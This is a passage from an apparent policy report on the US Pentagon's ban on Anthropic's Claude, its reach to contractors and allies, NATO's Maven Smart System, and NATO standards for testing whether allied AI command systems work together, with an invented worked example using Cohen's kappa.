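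Her warning also applies to European suppliers. Suppose a German company sold the Pentagon a model under a contract that ruled out a use German law forbids. Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon could treat the company's ability to enforce that limit as a supply-chain risk, even if the company and its government were friendly. The Pentagon would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no less intrusive measure would do, but the court did not make that test demanding. It accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining each contractor's uses of Claude.

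The majority also held that the Pentagon had cured any procedural mistake. Anthropic got no chance to respond before the ban took effect, but the Pentagon sent its supporting material on 19 March and considered the company's reply before reaffirming the decision in June. An allied supplier in the same position could therefore lose its American contracts for three months before getting an answer.

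The two rulings can both stand. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, because that section defines risk more narrowly. It also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. The courts therefore disagree about the motive for what was in practice a single campaign against the company.

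On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

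A win for Anthropic would remove the statutory basis for telling contractors to exclude Claude from their Pentagon work. It would not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude again. Even Lin accepted that the department is free to choose its AI supplier.

### How the ban reaches contractors

Most companies encounter a designation as a contract clause. In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer issued a removal order covering all defence industry contracts and told officials to write the restriction into current and future ones. A main contractor then passes the duty down to its subcontractors, which is called flow-down. An American restriction can therefore reach a workshop in Portugal that has never dealt with the Pentagon.

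The clause may be wider or narrower than the statute behind it. According to Wiley, the Justice Department told Lin's court in March that the section 3252 designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular Pentagon job. On that reading, a contractor could still use Claude for commercial work or for other agencies. It could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon national security system, unless the Pentagon told it not to by some other means.

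The regulations under section 3252 make a similar distinction. They cover equipment that a Pentagon contract requires, or that a contractor uses to a significant extent in doing the work, but exclude equipment the contractor acquires incidentally. Claude looks incidental if a contractor's accounts department uses it to tidy up spreadsheets, but it is plainly covered if the contractor builds it into a targeting tool for the US Army.

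The government's concessions concerned section 3252, but the current designation rests on section 4713. The D.C. Circuit referred to "continued integration of Claude into the Department's information systems", which suggests a concern with products that end up inside Pentagon systems. But the court also relieved the department of having to sort through each contractor's uses. It is therefore uncertain whether an engineer may still use Claude to write code for a Pentagon system, and a contractor should get the answer in writing from the contracting officer.

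Companies may stop using a banned supplier even for work the ban doesn't cover. After the September ruling, lawyers at the American firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company with hundreds of Pentagon contracts might find it cheaper to ban Claude everywhere than to prove that none of its Pentagon projects used it. It could extend that ban to its foreign branches without any legal duty to do so.

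### Taking Claude out of Maven

The removal order required Pentagon offices to take out Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days. The D.C. Circuit dates the order to 6 March, which puts the deadline on 2 September, but Lin dates it to 5 March.

Civilian agencies had moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's post, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models within a week. Their staff mostly lost a standalone tool. In Maven, Palantir had connected Claude to military data and to officers' work with that data, so closing an account would have left the system without some of its functions.

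According to evidence in Lin's order, an installed Claude model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot update it like ordinary software. A new model has to replace the old one completely. Before it goes into use, the cloud provider and the Pentagon test its security, and evaluators give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Lin was describing the move from one Claude model to the next. A model from another company would presumably need the same checks, and Palantir would also have to rewrite instructions it had tuned to Claude.

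The same evidence suggests that the Pentagon was not at risk of suddenly losing Claude. A copy already running on its systems would have kept working if Anthropic had withdrawn, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a handover. The six months gave the Pentagon time to carry out its own decision.

The deadline does not prove that every copy of Claude had been removed by September. News outlets reported in April that the National Security Agency was starting to deploy Mythos, and the government gave Lin no evidence to explain why it would use a model from a company it considered an intolerable risk. The one-year waivers in NSPM-11 do not explain the deployment, because they belong to a separate rule that Trump issued in June. An ally that exchanges data with an American unit through Maven should ask which model the unit now uses and whether the unit has permission to keep Claude for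 longer.

### Testing the reach abroad

Both lawsuits were about Anthropic's own exclusion, so neither court had to decide what the ban means for a foreign government or company. The answers below apply the wording of the statutes and the government's statements to five arrangements.

Suppose a Norwegian company makes a sensor for a missile that an American manufacturer sells to the Pentagon. Section 4713 applies to the company's subcontract because it covers subcontracts for Pentagon work and makes no exception for foreign companies. If the sensor's software includes Claude, the manufacturer will have to insist on a replacement. By the government's account of section 3252, the company could still use Claude in its work for the Norwegian navy. The manufacturer might demand a promise that the company doesn't use Claude anywhere in its business, but that would be commercial pressure rather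 than a legal requirement. It remains unsettled whether section 4713 bars the company from using Claude as a coding tool on the missile contract.

When several countries fund a programme together, the ban's reach depends on who signs the contract. The Pentagon buys the F-35 fighter for itself and for partner countries that helped to pay for its development. If a programme like that contained Claude, the ban would bind the contractor for the whole contract, and the partners would receive the version without Claude even if they didn't want it. If NCIA or the Dutch defence ministry signed instead, neither statute would apply directly, because the buyer would not be an American agency. The United States could still make removing Claude a condition of its funding, but that would be a political decision under the programme's rules.

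It is hard to tell how far a ban reaches when an ally buys a system that American forces also use to command troops. Section 3252 protects American national security systems, and the Pentagon could argue that a shared system becomes one when American forces depend on it. Neither court had to consider that argument. A partner country should settle this in the programme agreement before anyone installs a model.

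The British Ministry of Defence is an example of an ally that uses an American contractor's product under its own contract. It gets Anthropic's models mainly through Palantir. The law does not restrict this use, because the ministry is not an American agency and Palantir's work for it is not work for the Pentagon. The Justice Department said in March that contractors could keep using Claude for other customers, at least under section 3252.

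Palantir has a commercial reason to drop Claude from its foreign versions. If the American version runs on another company's model, keeping Claude in the British one means testing two sets of software and fixing faults in both. The British contract, rather than either statute, would determine whether Palantir could make the change without permission. The same question applies to NATO's version of Maven.

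Finally, suppose that the Estonian defence ministry has no American defence contract and buys Claude directly from Anthropic for office work. The designation has no legal effect on this purchase, so Anthropic may still sell Claude and the ministry may still use it. Washington would have to use export law to stop the sale. A cautious buyer might still look at Anthropic's finances, because the company told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

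## How to trace an allied system back to its American suppliers

To work out how an American ban would affect its system, an ally needs to know which American companies the system relies on. The name on the contract is a poor guide, because a ministry that bought a command system from Palantir may never have dealt with the developer of the language model inside it or the owner of the servers.

To find an allied system's American suppliers, an official can pick one task that staff depend on, such as summarising the night's drone reports, and list everything needed to produce the summary. That list usually has six layers: the chips and cloud services that do the computing; the model that writes the text; the platform that connects the model to military data; the data itself, which often belongs to several countries; the people who write and install updates; and the support staff who keep the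 system running.

| Layer | Who owns it | Whose law governs it | What replacing it involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and cloud | The owner of the data centre and of the machines in it | The country where the machines stand and the cloud company's home country | Moving the software to other machines and getting security approval again |
| Model | The developer, though a customer may hold a copy of the weights | The developer's home country, plus the licence terms | Testing another model on the same tasks and rewriting the instructions |
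| Integrating platform | Usually the software company, with the buyer holding a licence | The law named in the contract and the company's home country | Reconnecting every data source and rebuilding the applications |
| Data | The country or command that supplied each item | The supplying country's sharing rules, and the home country of any company that can read the data | Moving the data with its access restrictions intact |
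| Updates | Whoever writes them; the customer may control installation | The home country of whoever writes them | Finding someone who can repair software they did not write |
| Support staff | Their employer supplies them | Their employer's home country and the host's clearance rules | Training the customer's own people |

More than one country's law can apply to a layer. If an American cloud company owns a server in Frankfurt, German law applies to the server. The CLOUD Act, an American law of 2018, also lets American authorities demand data that the company controls, wherever the data is stored. If the German government owns the server and the company has no access to it, the company cannot hand over the data on it.

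The replacement time should run from the decision to drop a supplier until staff can do the same work again, since installation may be the shortest part of that period.

### Maven at NATO

NATO's version of Maven, MSS NATO, is a useful case because officials and Palantir executives have discussed it publicly in unusual detail. NCIA and Palantir completed the sole-source purchase on 25 March 2025, about six months after NATO set out its requirement. SHAPE defended the choice to Rozouvan by citing Maven's use in nine member nations, including in real operations. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* suggests that Maven appealed to NATO because Palantir built it to combine separate American military databases, and NATO has struggled for decades with members' incompatible technology.

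NATO did not disclose the price. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* mentions a $480 million contract, but the US Army awarded that contract in 2024.

The joint command in Norfolk, Virginia, was due to start receiving the system in April or May 2026, after SHAPE and Brunssum, according to Rozouvan's *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*. On 22 June it reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reported in November that everyone in Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's operations, could use Maven and that all 32 members had access. A country with access through NATO may still keep Maven out of its own forces, as Germany and France have.

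Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs NATO's Maven task force, says the system runs on NATO's own servers in its own data centre (AFCEA, *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*). If he is right, no cloud company can cut off the main system. ThreatCluster's *NATO Integrates AI-Powered Solutions to Enhance Military Intelligence* (2026), a machine-written digest, says the version used at a November 2025 industry event ran on Amazon's cloud in Stockholm. That is weak evidence, and the event may have used separate machines, but it is a reason to ask where test and training copies run. An official would also need to know who made the chips. Chips already in the servers will keep working, so an American restriction would matter mainly when NATO needed more.

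NATO has not disclosed which language models its staff use in Maven. A SHAPE statement, republished by NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), describes the platform as supporting "any AI model" and gives France's Mistral AI and America's Meta as examples, but does not specify versions or which models are used for which tasks. Since NATO has approved the system for its classified network, the models probably run inside that network rather than on their makers' machines. In that case, neither Mistral nor Meta could withdraw a working copy, though a licence might still restrict its use.

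An ally cannot fill this gap by looking at the American version. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the American version reaches language models through another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform, and that the model it used was Claude. The Pentagon has since ordered Claude's removal, and the US Marine Corps told Rozouvan and Barton that it would not use Claude in Maven (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). NATO has not named Claude among the models in its version.

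Palantir says its software can work with many models, but the Pentagon still found it hard to switch between them. Its under secretary Emil Michael said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that adding others to classified systems took a lot of work. Switching would be easier for NATO if it has already installed and approved models from both Mistral and Meta. An official should ask whether staff have ever switched a real task from one to the other.

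The platform would be much harder to replace. NATO connected 15 systems to Maven in less than a year, and Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that the platform gained more than 50 applications during 2025. Palantir's Fiona Bradley told AFCEA that NATO owns all the MSS NATO software. Software companies usually keep their code and sell a licence to use it, so a lawyer should check what NATO owns under the contract. If it owns only the applications its staff built, it may not be able to run them on another company's platform.

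NATO took about 21 months to get from the requirement, in the autumn of 2024, to full capability in June 2026, which gives a rough idea of how long a replacement would take. The purchase was one of the fastest in NATO's history, and a competition would probably take longer. The Dutch House of Representatives has called for an alternative to Palantir within two years, which looks tight by this measure.

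David says NATO owns all the data in the system. But its members can limit how NATO uses what they share. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's head of AI, gives the example of an image that a country marks "not for targeting". Staff can attach that restriction to the image so that it never appears in Maven's targeting tools. A replacement platform would have to enforce the same restrictions from its first day, or countries might stop sharing. Maven follows two NATO standards for such labels, which should make it easier to switch platforms.

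David also says that NATO controls all updates. He presumably means that NATO decides what to install, since Palantir still develops the underlying software. In October 2026 Ukraine reported restrictions on its use of Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service, and European officials worried about other American technology. *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* (Gray, 2026) reports an interview in which Louis Mosley, Palantir's head for Britain and Europe, responded to these concerns. He said "there are no kill switches" and that neither Palantir nor the US government could turn Maven off from outside.

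Mosley has a commercial interest in saying so, but his account fits David's description of the servers. That account rules out only a sudden shutdown. If Palantir stopped sending security fixes, by choice or on Washington's orders, Maven would keep running with a growing number of known weaknesses.

Mosley says that customers can operate Maven without Palantir's employees, and that any who do help are security-cleared citizens of the country concerned. In Poland they would be Polish, but NATO is not a country, so his answer doesn't establish which nationalities work at SHAPE. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre reported in *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025) that Palantir engineers were developing the system alongside a growing number of NATO specialists in August 2025. NATO could find out how much it still needs Palantir's engineers by running an exercise without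 them.

### Britain's route to Claude

Britain has published more about its contract with Palantir than about the models it gets through that contract. In the procurement notice *UK5* (2025), the UK Ministry of Defence announced a £240.6 million agreement for software licences and support. The ministry awarded the contract directly, without a competition, and expects it to run from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2029. An earlier deal, described in ITPro's *MoD targets ‘integrated’ data-driven armed forces with £75m Palantir deal*, was worth less than a third as much.

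The supplier is Palantir Technologies UK, a British company with an American parent. The ministry can therefore enforce the contract against a British company, but that company may depend on its parent for software, and the parent must obey American law.

Britain's Ministry of Defence gets Anthropic's models mainly through Palantir. In a comment for the University of Oxford (2026), Rosen asks who would pay if an allied programme had to remove them. In March 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what assurances Palantir had given about the American designation of Anthropic. Lord Coaker, a defence minister, replied on 8 April that the ministry was "satisfied that appropriate assurances are in place" (Parallel Parliament, *Palantir*, 2026), but he did not describe them or mention Claude.

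Another defence minister, Luke Pollard, told Parliament that any change to the data arrangements needs the ministry's explicit consent, according to UK Defence Journal. His assurance covers where British data goes and who may use it, but Palantir could change the model that reads the data while the ministry kept full control of both. If Palantir wanted to replace Claude in all its military products, a right to consent to a change of model would matter more than the right over data.

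### OpenAI's work with NATO

In March 2026, soon after signing with the Pentagon, OpenAI was considering a contract for NATO's unclassified networks. Sam Altman had initially said the plan covered all of NATO's networks, including classified ones, but an OpenAI spokesperson said he had misspoken. The technology site Techzine, which reported the correction, noted that the talks might not lead to a contract. The distinction matters because losing a model on an unclassified network would disrupt office work, while losing one on a classified network could disrupt the planning of an operation.

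The cybersecurity arrangement OpenAI announced on 17 November does not show that its models run on NATO's classified networks, though NATO's monthly use is already well beyond that of a small trial.

The models were also used in Crossed Swords, an exercise held in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November. Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026) reports that participants used OpenAI's Daybreak programme to build, deploy and evaluate AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out a series of steps. Tucker's *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped them, so its support staff also belong on the map, at least for the exercise.

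Agents can make a model harder to replace. Staff can compare two models that only answer questions by giving both the same questions. But when an agent also runs commands on a network, its builders have to recheck every step with the new model, because a small difference in one answer can change what the agent does next. NCIA's general manager, Dylan Browne, said the agency would build a deeper understanding of "token consumption, usage patterns and the underlying economics" as use grows. The agency will need that information to estimate how long it would take to replace a model.

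A cut-off would do less damage to some of this work. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software used across EU institutions. The fixes are already public and will protect users even if ENISA loses access to the models. ENISA and the EU institutions' cyber-response team also reviewed 27 software projects with several AI models, so they already have experience with alternatives, at least for this job.

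### Why allies buy what America uses

*Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reported on 30 November that Poland has signed its own contract for Maven. *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the deal at $300 million. American procurement law did not require Poland to buy Maven, but American use of the system can make it an easier choice.

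A buyer can point to Maven's record in combat. Lubecke calls it "combat-proven", and CSIS reports that it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. According to Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2026), British ministers similarly cited the technology's effect on operations in Ukraine as a reason for the 2022 agreement with Palantir. Even a European company with good software can't offer such evidence if that software has never been used in a large war.

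NATO then trains people to use Maven. More than 100 people joined the August 2025 course in Norway. In November, NCIA took part in a four-day event at SHAPE where five teams, chosen from 31 proposals, learned to build tools on Maven (NCIA, 2025). Officers who return to their national forces will already know how to use it.

Maven's security approval gives it another advantage. David's team got authority to operate on NATO's secure network in under six months, which he described as a record. A competitor would have to go through the same process before handling the same data. National authorities still make their own decisions, but they can use NATO's approval as a starting point.

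Allies may also feel pressure to use the same systems as the United States, NATO's largest member. US European Command in Stuttgart was already a heavy user of Maven when NATO bought it. Britain's notice describes what it is buying as "interoperable with NATO and other allied nations Palantir systems", which is the most direct evidence that other countries' purchases influenced an ally's choice. Americans hold the two leading posts in NATO's Maven task force, but their influence is limited because the allies had agreed to the purchase together.

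A simpler explanation is that Maven was the best product available. CSIS cites an assessment that an American army corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one with more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If those figures are even roughly right, a commander would want Maven whoever else used it. The German and French objections fit this explanation too, because they were not about how well Maven works. Both governments worried about depending on an American company, and the head of Germany's cyber command called it "inconceivable" for a private company's employees to have access to the national military database.

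But the army comparison was with an older way of working, not with a rival product. NATO and Britain both bought Maven without a competition, so neither purchase shows that it would have beaten the alternatives. NATO also bought the system before testing it. David called an exercise planned for after the August 2025 training the command's "first real test" of the system. And "best available" partly reflects earlier American spending. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, and in 2024, before NATO became a customer, it issued contracts worth more than $500 million to extend the system to thousands of American users, according to Breaking Defense.

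Quality probably explains much of the demand for Maven, and American adoption helps explain why NATO was willing to skip a competition. But allies will not necessarily copy an American ban, because joining a system that others use brings immediate benefits, while removing a working model costs money and may leave staff with a worse one.

Comparing Maven with France's own AI command system, Arcadia, could provide a better test. France tried out Arcadia during a NATO exercise in 2026, after General Patrick Justel, the deputy chief of its army staff, questioned whether to adopt Maven "blindly". If NATO gave both systems the same data and tasks in one exercise, other allies could compare them before deciding how much weight to give American use of Maven.

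## How to test whether allied systems still work together

Before NATO could test Maven and Arcadia on the same data, someone would have to decide what counts as working together. NATO has tested for decades whether one country's system can read another's messages, but it does not seem to have published a test of whether two AI systems would treat the same message the same way. Its existing tests could therefore show no change after the Pentagon replaces a model, even if the new model treats messages differently.

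### How a STANAG comes into force

A NATO standardisation agreement, or STANAG, records that members have agreed to implement a standard. Members have agreed hundreds of STANAGs, on subjects from aerial refuelling to formats for sharing intelligence, according to NATO's *Standardization* (2022).

The NATO Standardization Office's *Directive for the Production, Maintenance and Management of NATO Standardization Documents* (2022) sets out the procedure for producing a standard. A senior committee approves the requirement and gives the work to a group of national experts, who must look for a suitable existing standard, including civilian ones, before writing a new one. The committee then approves the draft and sets a deadline for the allies' replies and the conditions for the standard to come into force. The Standardization Office sends the draft to the allies for ratification. If the replies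 meet the conditions and nobody objects, the allies have a final ten working days to raise an objection. If none does, the Office's director signs the standard into force.

An ally can ratify all or part of a standard, with or without reservations. An ally that misses the deadline to reply can still do so after the standard takes effect. A supplier's claim that its product "meets the STANAG" therefore doesn't establish that two countries can use it together. The official should look up both countries in NATO's standards database, which records national ratifications, and check for reservations. To check implementation separately, the directive suggests asking whether a country has put the standard into its procurement programmes, whether anyone tested the equipment on delivery, and whether the country applies the standard only in multinational operations. The Czech Ministry of Defence's *Standardization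 in NATO* calls the system "basically voluntary", though states can agree to make some standards mandatory.

NATO reviews each standard at least every five years and may keep it unchanged. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's list of current NATO standards, *Каталог чинних стандартів НАТО* (2026), includes a 1986 guide to equipment for telling friend from foe. A good message format can last that long, but the Pentagon wants new frontier models within 30 days of release, so a standard that named particular models would be out of date before the allies had ratified it. A fast-track procedure has shorter deadlines but still requires consensus. A useful AI standard would therefore have to cover outputs, records and tests rather than particular models.

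### From standards to a working network

Each STANAG covers one subject, but a multinational headquarters needs dozens of standards to work at the same time. Federated Mission Networking (FMN) brings these standards together. NATO Allied Command Transformation (2023) describes it as a framework of people, processes and technology for setting up, using and closing down the networks for an operation. "Federated" means that each country brings its own network and connects it to the others under common rules. The idea grew out of the war in Afghanistan.

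FMN specifications come out in numbered editions called spirals. Each lists the standards participants should support and explains how to set up the shared services. The reference article *Federated Mission Networking* describes the specifications as vendor-neutral, with a ten-year roadmap that NATO keeps extending. A separate validation process identifies problems in current systems so that later specifications can fix them.

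Upgrades take years. The standards profile for Spiral 5 is dated December 2022, but an October 2025 procurement document from NATO (2025) still listed non-compliance with FMN specifications as a shortfall in the communications systems NATO deploys on operations, and warned that this reduced the alliance's ability to command the forces assigned to it. The United States has difficulties too. In AFCEA's *A New Vision for Mission Partner Networking*, Jason Martin, who runs acquisition at the Pentagon's network agency, says coalition networks have not improved enough since Afghanistan.

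Countries test their systems together at the annual Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise (CWIX) in Poland, where they connect their equipment and run planned exchanges. A French system might send a drone's position to a Polish one, and the testers would check that the message arrived and that the drone appeared in the right place on the map with its identity unchanged. Engineers can then fix any failures before an operation. A pass applies only to the versions tested, so an ally needs to test again if its supplier replaces the model or the platform.

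### Standards for an AI command system

The table lists the main NATO standards for an AI-supported command system. Officials can check for later editions in *NISP Baseline 16* (2024), NATO's catalogue of interoperability standards.

| What the systems exchange | Main standards | What the standards settle | What an AI system can still get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | STANAG 5500 and 7149 | The structure of formatted messages and the catalogue of message types | A summary leaves out the sentence that mattered |
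| Tracks, meaning an object's position over time | STANAG 5516 (Link 16) for tactical data links; 4676 for tracks from surveillance; 5527 for friendly forces | How to express position, time and identity | The model calls a civilian aircraft hostile, in a perfectly valid field |
| Imagery | STANAG 4545 for still images; 4609 for video; 4559 for searching another country's image library | File formats and search requests | The model misses a vehicle under a net |
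| Security labels | STANAG 4774 and 4778 | How to write a label and attach it to data | A summary of two sources carries the label of only one |

FMN also relies on civilian standards that any company can use. NATO's *User Applications*, part of the Spiral 5 profile, includes the chat protocol XMPP, the image format JPEG 2000 and several map formats.

Data labels matter more once a model combines documents, because staff can no longer tell from the network alone who may see the result. American officials told AFCEA that the publication ACP 240 offers a common framework for protecting data according to its labels instead of the network it travels on.

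Some organisations that need NATO standards (STANAGs) don't have access to them. The European Union had to ask for access, and NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte released a set of STANAGs to the European Commission and the EU's diplomatic service soon after taking office, according to the EU's security research institute, EUISS (2026). A ministry that includes a STANAG in a tender should check that every bidder can get the text.

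### What NATO has standardised for AI

NATO's revised AI strategy aims to increase interoperability between all AI systems in the alliance, but most of the relevant standards cover those systems' inputs and outputs. Work on AI itself has focused on responsible use.

The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board is responsible for that work. In February 2023 the board began writing a certification standard to help companies and institutions show that new AI projects comply with international law and NATO's principles. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave a target of the end of that year for completing it. NATO does not appear to have announced its completion since. Under the board's description, published by NATO, NATO bodies must comply with the standard "once issued". Until then, the people in charge of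 NATO's AI projects periodically assess themselves against the principles. The board also produces toolkits, which member states can choose to use.

Even a finished certificate might not help much with interoperability, because two systems could both comply with the law and still rank the same two drones differently when setting which to deal with first.

No public NATO standard seems to cover how a model should behave in a military task, though officials with access should also search the restricted part of the database. There is also no obvious common format for evaluation results, so a Danish test report may lack information a Canadian tester needs. Prompts, the instructions given to a model, have no obvious common standard either. Two headquarters can install identical models and get different answers because one told its model to flag anything unusual and the other told it to avoid false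 alarms.

FMN's chat protocol will deliver a request from a software agent just as it delivers one from a sergeant, and the basic protocol doesn't require the sender to reveal which it is. A receiving headquarters would want to know whether the sender is an agent, who authorised it and what it had already done. *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026) proposes that states declare their limits on autonomous action in machine-readable form before they share a system that can act autonomously. Software could then at least check those limits.

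Agreeing on evaluation is hard even among the US armed services, which belong to one department but don't have to accept each other's results. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a US Navy officer, gives the example of an Air Force model that predicts faults in aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, Navy testers would start again and wouldn't even have to read the Air Force's evidence. Each service decides how large a sample it needs and which statistical methods are valid. The services also label data differently, so the Navy might have to reformat its own test data before starting.

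Courtney wants the services to standardise the documents that describe models and datasets. NATO could do this too without asking its 32 members to accept the same level of risk. A Norwegian tester could then understand how Italian testers got a result, even if the Norwegian rejected it.

### A test in four levels

An allied official can test joint operation at four levels, in the order below. A failure at one level makes later results hard to interpret. For example, if a report never reaches a model, the official can't tell whether the model would have assessed it correctly.

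| Level | What to check | How an American decision could cause a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | The data arrives, on time, at a system that may receive it | An ally loses a service that both countries used |
| Data format | The receiving system reads every field correctly | A contractor's replacement product supports an older version of the standard |
| Shared meaning | Both sides mean the same thing by each value | New software calculates "confidence" in another way |
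| Consistent judgement | Both sides reach compatible conclusions from the same facts | One country changes its model, its prompts or its filters |

CWIX and the STANAGs deal mainly with the first two rows, though some standards also define terms. Shared meaning is harder to achieve with AI because models produce values that look more precise than they are. Suppose a Dutch and an American system both mark a vehicle as a tank with a confidence of 0.8. Testers have checked that the Dutch system is right in about eight in ten of the detections it scores at 0.8, but the American system's 0.8 is a raw score that nobody has compared with real results. The number passes between the systems without error, but a commander who treats both detections as equally reliable is making a mistake.

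*The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration* (Warner and Romansky, 2026) calls for a common vocabulary for military AI across services, agencies and countries. A test plan should define its terms before anyone compares results. If one team counts a refusal as a failure and another leaves refusals out, their scores will differ for the same model.

The European land forces' research group Finabel makes the case for testing judgement separately. It argues, in a piece republished in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *One more challenge to EU unity*, that interoperability frameworks cover connections and data but overlook whether decision-support systems reach compatible decisions. Finabel is mainly concerned with military systems built around fixed, understandable rules. Testers can compare such rules on paper, but they have to compare large language models by their answers.

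### An invented example

In a hypothetical test with invented figures, Poland and the Netherlands each run an AI system that reads drone reports and gives each report a priority of 1, 2 or 3. The two systems exchange 200 reports, and each system reads every field without an error, so the score at the format level is 100%.

The testers then compare priorities. The two models agree on 164 reports, or 82%, and disagree on 36. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck. If each model used the three priorities equally often and chose at random, they would still agree on a third of the reports. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for this purpose, removes the expected luck:

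(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.82 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.73

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The models' agreement is about 73% of the way from chance to perfect.

A format test would miss the 36 disagreements because it checks only that the priority field contains a 1, 2 or 3, and both answers pass. The file doesn't show that the same report appears at the top of a Polish officer's screen and at the bottom of a Dutch officer's. If the two countries share one air-defence battery, they may not discover the disagreement until both request it.

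The raw percentage can also mislead an official who sees only that figure in a summary, by making the systems look more consistent than they are. Suppose instead that there are only two priorities, routine and urgent, and each model marks 180 of the 200 reports as routine. Chance alone would be expected to produce 82% agreement, so if the models agreed on 82% of the reports, kappa would be zero. They could agree on 162 routine reports and only two urgent ones. Each model would have marked 20 reports as urgent, but the other would have marked 18 of those as routine.

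Testers should list the disagreements between the two countries' models by type and decide which ones would matter. Confusing priorities 2 and 3, for example, might cause a delay of a few minutes. They should also run each model twice on the same reports, since a language model can give different answers to the same input. Officers from both countries should sort the reports by hand, without seeing the models' answers. If the officers agree on only 80% of the reports, the models' disagreements may simply reflect a difference between the two armies. Two models can also agree because they make the same mistake, so the test needs some reports for which the right answer is known.

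To find the cause, the testers could give both models the same written definition of each priority and rerun the test. If agreement rises to 95%, most of the disagreement came from different definitions, and the two countries can fix it by agreeing on shared ones. If agreement stays near 82%, the models weigh the facts differently.

With a sample of 200 reports, the 82% figure has a margin of error of roughly five percentage points either way, so a fall to 80% after a change of model could be noise, but a fall to 65% almost certainly isn't. An ally watching American procurement can keep the same set of reports, hide part of it from suppliers so that nobody can tune a model to it, and repeat the test whenever either side changes its model.

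NATO has no published pass mark for such a test, and a single one would make little sense. Agreement of 82% might be enough for sorting maintenance requests but would be far too low for air-raid warnings.

### The Arcadia trial

France planned to test Arcadia with allies at CWIX from 8 to 26 June 2026. The main public account is a preview by Ruitenberg (2026), *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*. France developed the system with companies including Mistral AI, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus. The army had already used it in the Dacian Fall exercise in Romania and in Orion 26 in France. General Justel presented it as France's "response to Maven".

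His technical argument was that Arcadia's developers had designed it to meet the FMN standards, while Maven had not integrated them. Palantir replied that Maven is "compliant with the principles of FMN" and that the company was working with NATO towards official certification. A SHAPE spokesman said that NATO's version of Maven is compatible and that countries are free to choose their own systems.

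These statements can be reconciled, because a product can follow FMN principles and exchange data with other systems before it has passed every certification step. Colonel David's team was still "focused on securing final certification" in June. Maven's security approval concerns the protection of classified information, so it doesn't show whether Maven is FMN-certified. Officials should ask for the FMN certificate and for the spiral and software version it covers. France should provide the same information about Arcadia, because a system designed to meet a standard has not necessarily passed the test.

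Neither France nor NATO appears to have published results from the trial. The preview did not list the allied systems that Arcadia would connect to, the number of exchanges or the conditions for a pass. The test it described would show whether Arcadia works with allied systems, but not whether it gives better advice than Maven. The French army has also built Berthier, a language model for staff officers. If Arcadia uses Berthier while a neighbouring headquarters uses another model in Maven, a successful exchange of messages would not test the judgement level.

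Commercial interest has grown faster than the evidence. By September, Thales was in "quite advanced" discussions with several NATO countries about its AI-powered command system (Ruitenberg, 2026, *Thales in ‘quite advanced’ talks with NATO countries on AI-powered command software*). Those countries could ask Thales and the French army for the CWIX results before they sign contracts.

### When the rules forbid sharing

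Two systems can pass every technical test and still exchange no data because the rules forbid it. Major General Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official, said in May 2026 that the alliance needs new classification guides, data-use policies and rules on who may receive AI-generated intelligence. *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (Wentling, 2026) reports that the 32 members currently rely on exceptions and workarounds to share even commercial data.

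AI worsens the old problem of classifying reports that combine several sources. If a model summarises a secret Polish report together with a satellite picture that NATO bought from a company, someone has to decide how secret the summary is and which allies may read it. The label standards only pass that decision from one system to another. An officer can review every summary when a human analyst writes three a day, but if a model writes 3,000, either the reviews fall behind or the system labels everything at the highest level and most allies never see it.

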